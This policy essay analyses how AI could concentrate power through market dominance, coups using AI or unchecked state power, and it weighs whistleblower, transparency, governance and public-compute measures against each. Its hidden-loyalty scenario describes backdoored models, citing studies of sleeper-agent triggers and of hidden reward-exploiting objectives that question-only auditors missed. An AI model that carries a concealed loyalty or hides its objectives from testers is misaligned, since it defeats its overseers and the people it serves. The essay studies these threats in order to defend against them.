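One or a few companies could come to dominate the economy. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that several layers of the AI supply chain are already highly concentrated. Training a model costs a great deal and answering a question costs little, so one company may be able to serve everyone more cheaply than two could. The wealth of such a company could become political power. Rose Hadshar points out in her 80,000 Hours article that democratic governments now have a selfish reason to look after citizens, because citizens work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear. In a later interview for 80,000 Hours, she described a scenario without a coup, in which elections continue, newly rich voters choose whoever offers them the most, and a handful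 of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group inside a company or a government could also use AI to seize control. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and they fail when those people refuse. In August 1991, Soviet commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within three days. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need for that cooperation. The paper warns about leaders who replace staff with AI systems that obey only them, executives at AI companies who build a hidden loyalty into systems that an army later buys, and a few insiders who keep for themselves AI that is far better than people at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

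The most doubtful step in their argument is that armies would give AI systems real military power before they could trust those systems. Hadshar concedes that militaries will probably be cautious and that mature democracies almost never have coups. But she argues that competition between great powers could rush the decision, and that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup. Plotters would also need to trust the AI systems, since a system that doesn't reliably obey its makers might turn on the plotters too.

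Leaders who already command the army and the police could use AI to remove the checks on their power without staging a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated bureaucracies alongside loyal automated militaries as ways to concentrate power. A president who had replaced prosecutors and tax inspectors with obedient software could ignore a court order that human staff would have felt bound to follow. Each step might be lawful and might even save money, so there may be no point at which anyone raises the alarm.

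### What the sceptics show

The best-developed doubts are about economic dominance. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that companies a little behind the leaders can catch up cheaply. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, and less than two years later DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, excluding research costs. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million in two years.

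Adding computing power also brings smaller and smaller gains. If doubling a model's performance takes a thousand times as much computing power, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would reach about 79% of the leader's performance. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a large user base gives a lasting advantage, because companies now improve their models mainly by having them practise on problems in virtual environments. They would leave the market alone for now, since the hope of temporary profits drives innovation. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, so some people close to the safety camp disagree with anti-monopoly advocates on this point.

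Their essay deliberately leaves out chips and cloud computing, where a few companies can profit whichever AI developer wins. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Models could be cheap while a few companies still own most of the machines that run them.

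The argument also assumes that rivals will always be able to copy the leader's models. Hadshar worries that a company whose AI could do AI research might improve its systems faster than rivals could catch up. It could then keep its best model private, which would leave less for others to copy. A model with 79% of the leader's performance would also be good enough for drafting contracts, but perhaps not for defending a network against a better hacker. Goldstein and Salib sketch a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and are still "immensely powerful". Their argument makes it seem less likely that one company will own the economy, but it does little to reassure anybody who fears a coup or an unchecked state.

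### The four measures against each danger

The table gives the most that each measure could plausibly do.

| Measure | A few companies dominate the economy | A small group seizes control | A state removes checks on itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protections | Little, since dominance is mostly legal and visible | Potentially a lot, if a participant reports early to someone able to act | Some, while courts and legislators remain independent |
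| Transparency mandates | Little; data summaries may help rivals slightly | Some, but the plotters may write the disclosures | Little, since the laws bind AI developers and not the agencies that use AI |
| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | Much less since the profit cap ended | Some, through the power to replace directors and halt releases | Uncertain, since a government contract may not count as a safety decision |
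| Public compute | Little at its present size | Some, if independent testers can inspect the models | Could help or harm, depending on who runs it |

**Economic dominance.** Public compute would weaken the hold Amazon, Microsoft and Google have over other companies only if it offered those companies a real alternative, and no existing public cluster is nearly large enough. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) asks for a public research commons with frontier-scale computing power, but nobody has funded one. OpenAI's profit cap would have worked more directly, but it would have bound only one company even if opponents of the conversion had saved it.

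A 2020 federal whistleblower law protects employees who report criminal cartels, such as price-fixing between rivals, but not those who report one company's monopolisation of a market. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably cover some reports of monopolisation, since it protects disclosures about AI-related breaches of any federal law. Even so, regulators already know that Amazon is large, and their usual difficulty is getting a court to order a remedy.

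Of these measures, whistleblower protection has the best chance of preventing a small group from seizing power. Executives who want to misuse a model need engineers to train it, and any of those engineers might warn the board or an official in time. Whistleblower protection becomes less effective as AI does more of the work, because fewer people know about the plan. It fails if the person who receives the warning is involved.

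Transparency mandates are weaker because the company writes its own disclosures. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, where a plot would probably begin, but plotters could not report honestly without exposing themselves. According to California, OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control came to light through the attorney general's inquiry, not through a published report. It is therefore important to combine any duty to publish with the power to ask questions and demand documents.

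OpenAI's nonprofit can replace directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. But a group that wanted to seize power could use a model without releasing it, and the committee could then step in only if somebody told it what was happening.

The four measures would do least to prevent the state from gaining unchecked power. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and AB 2013 exempts systems built for national security that only federal agencies can use. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes rules that would bind the state. Emergency AI systems would shut down automatically on a set date, independent boards could revoke an agency's permission to use a system, and agencies would have to report publicly on what they do with AI. None of the four campaigns has made these rules its main demand, though anyone who distrusts officials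 could support them.

### When exposure restrains the powerful

The case for whistleblowing and transparency depends on exposure restraining people with power. In "Seeing without Knowing" (2018), a paper on holding algorithms to account, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that transparency can be disconnected from power. Publishing a company's misconduct is supposed to shame those responsible into changing, but this works only if they are vulnerable to shame or someone else can force them to change. Ananny and Crawford add that a flood of disclosures can hide the important one, and that people can see inside a system without understanding it.

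Press coverage made OpenAI back down in 2024 over its agreements with departing staff, presumably because it needed its engineers' goodwill. Governments are harder to embarrass. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Two years later a federal appeals court held the programme unlawful and Congress ended it. Snowden's documents also brought wide attention to a separate law that lets the agency collect foreigners' communications from American companies, but Congress has repeatedly renewed that law. Snowden revealed the same sort of information about both programmes, and what followed depended on whether people with authority objected.

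Whistleblowers need to make disclosures before power becomes extremely concentrated, because afterward nobody is left who could act on them. The officials who receive disclosures can also lose their posts. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs who take complaints inside federal agencies. In September, a judge ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. Whistleblower laws protect the people who report, but the officials who receive their reports need protection too.

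### A model with a hidden loyalty

Suppose the executives of an AI company that sells software to the US military order a small team to train its next model to favour the executives whenever it can do so unnoticed. The model will pass its tests, and the military will deploy it.

**Who could know?** The engineers who prepare the training data would know most, along with anyone who reviews their code or the records of the training run. The executives could plausibly tell them that the work was a safety experiment, because companies do build deceptive models to study them. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

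Outside testers would have a poor chance of catching a political loyalty hidden in a model. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model they had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. That was one experiment, with an objective much simpler than political loyalty, but it suggests that public compute would help little unless testers could also inspect the model and its training data.

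**Who is protected?** SB 53 would protect an engineer who wrote to California's attorney general only if her report fell within the law's terms. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out crimes that a model commits at a human's direction, as LawAI explains, but it includes a model that evades the control of "its frontier developer or user". The army is the user here, and a model that secretly put the executives' wishes above its commanders' orders would arguably be evading the army's control. If the engineer works on safety incidents and reasonably believes that the result could kill more than 50 people, she could argue that the law protects her, though this argument is untested. Any employee could also report that the company had lied about how it manages catastrophic risk.

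She might be better protected under an older federal law, which covers employees of defence contractors who report an abuse of authority or a serious public danger connected with a defence contract. They can report to members of Congress, an inspector general or the Pentagon officials who oversee the contract. If the company sold only to banks, she would not have that protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect many of the same reports, has not passed.

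**Who receives the report, and who can stop the model?** Her choice of recipient matters a great deal.

| Recipient | What they could do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers and colleagues who can investigate | Halt the training run at once | They may belong to the plot |
| The company's directors | Dismiss the executives | SB 53's internal reports reach them only every three months |
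| The SSC, if the company is OpenAI | Require safeguards or block a release | Its part-time members depend largely on the company for information |
| California's attorney general | Investigate, sue and ask a judge for an order | He needs evidence that the company broke a law, and lawsuits are slow |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Alert the governor, legislators or federal officials | It has no clear power to make the company do anything |
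| Members of Congress | Hold hearings and demand documents | They would need time, and probably a new law, to stop a model |
| Pentagon officials | Refuse to deploy the model | They may sympathise with the plotters or be unable to confirm the claim |

The Pentagon could act fastest, because it can decline to buy the product. But the hardest step would be proving the accusation, since the model behaves well in every test that its buyer can run. The engineer would need training records, and an investigator would need the expertise to read them. LawAI thinks both California offices need specialists for this kind of work. Davidson and his co-authors recommend letting independent auditors search models and training data for hidden loyalties. A rule allowing this would mean that the army did not have to rely on one engineer to come forward.

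### Do the measures help incumbents or officials?

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so the technology industry's critics of regulation say that it protects the largest companies. If a safety framework and its reports cost $5 million a year, they would take 1% of revenue from a company that brings in $500 million and 0.05% from one that brings in $10 billion. SB 53 removes most of this burden from small companies by applying its full duties only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company that LawAI could identify from public information as certainly subject to those duties. Because the law initially applies most clearly to the market leader, it seems unlikely to entrench that company.

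SB 53 also does not cover the low-cost followers that Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters per token. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the law's threshold.

The objection is stronger against other rules. AB 2013 applies to a three-person startup as well as to Google, although a high-level summary of training data should not cost much. Mandatory tests before release would matter more, because companies that give their models away do a lot to hold prices down and may not earn enough to pay for audits. The federal proposals limit audits to the largest developers, which addresses much of this worry as long as legislators keep the limit.

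Revenue thresholds also create a gap. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars without selling a product. A company like that could train an extremely capable model and use it only internally, and California would not require it to produce a safety framework or regular summaries of internal risk. Anyone who fears a secret seizure of power should want a second test based on spending, which would cover developers that spend heavily but have no customers and still exempt startups that spend little.

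The opposite worry is that public compute would strengthen the state. Existing public clusters are too small for this to be a serious concern now, but it would become one if a government built the frontier-scale system that Konwinski wants and put it under one ministry. In the fictional scenario that opens Hadshar's article, the US government merges all American AI development into a single project to beat China, and a council of officials and executives ends up running the country's economy. Dividing public machines among universities and states, with independent committees to allocate them, would reduce that risk but make each cluster less powerful.

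The power to halt a dangerous model is harder to protect from abuse. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal government stop a model's deployment, which safety advocates have good reason to want. But a president could threaten to use that power against a company that refused to help him spy on opponents. Requiring judicial review and published reasons would make such abuse harder, but it would also delay the response to a real emergency.

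### Stronger measures that the camps do not share

Structural separation would bar a company from owning several stages of the AI supply chain. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models, or stopping chip designers from investing in AI developers, as possible forms. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes the problem this would solve, as the big cloud companies supply, compete with and invest in their own customers. Ramzanali (2026) argues that such integration makes the largest firms "largely impenetrable" to conventional antitrust. Separation would reduce economic dominance more than all four shared measures together, but courts are reluctant to order it. In September 2025, the judge who had found Google's search monopoly illegal declined to make the company sell its Chrome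 browser, partly because AI chatbots had brought new competition. Safety advocates also have reason to hesitate, since more independent developers could speed up the AI race, and a separated company could still build a model with a hidden loyalty.

Limits on model size appeal mainly to safety advocates. A cap on training compute could slow a dangerous race and keep the richest company from pulling ahead simply by buying more chips. The cap would have to fall over time as training methods improve. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would in two years allow models that take 8 × 10²⁶ today. Exemptions are a bigger danger for anyone worried about concentrated power. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that alone could develop advanced AI while its members banned such work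 everywhere else. That would end the race by creating a monopoly, and the public's safety would then depend on who controlled the consortium. Startups and universities that want to challenge the leaders would have the most to lose from a cap without such an exemption, so anti-monopoly advocates might oppose it on their behalf.

Public ownership became a mainstream proposal in 2026. Hajdari (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of AI companies such as OpenAI, that Sam Altman asked to meet him about it, and that Trump also wants the public to have some stake. Giving the public half of the profits would do a lot to reduce inequality, but the effect on power depends on who casts the votes. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints the directors through its special shares, so a government with half of the ordinary shares would receive half of the dividends without controlling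 the company. If legislators also gave the government control, whoever led it would gain the kind of power over AI that Davidson and his co-authors fear. An independent fund that paid citizens directly, as Alaska's does with oil money, would avoid some of that danger but would leave the executives in charge.

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends measures that address a seizure of power more directly. Governments would require military AI to follow the law rather than any individual's orders, and would buy critical systems from several suppliers so that no single company could control them all through hidden loyalties. AI companies would share their most capable systems with outside bodies, such as legislatures and auditors, instead of reserving them for a few executives. Buying from several suppliers also fits the aims of anti-monopoly advocates, and ethics advocates could apply a rule about lawful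 conduct to police software that discriminates. These measures would not stop a company from becoming extremely rich. They also depend on leaders agreeing to limit their own power, and that agreement is easiest to get before anyone knows who will have the advantage.
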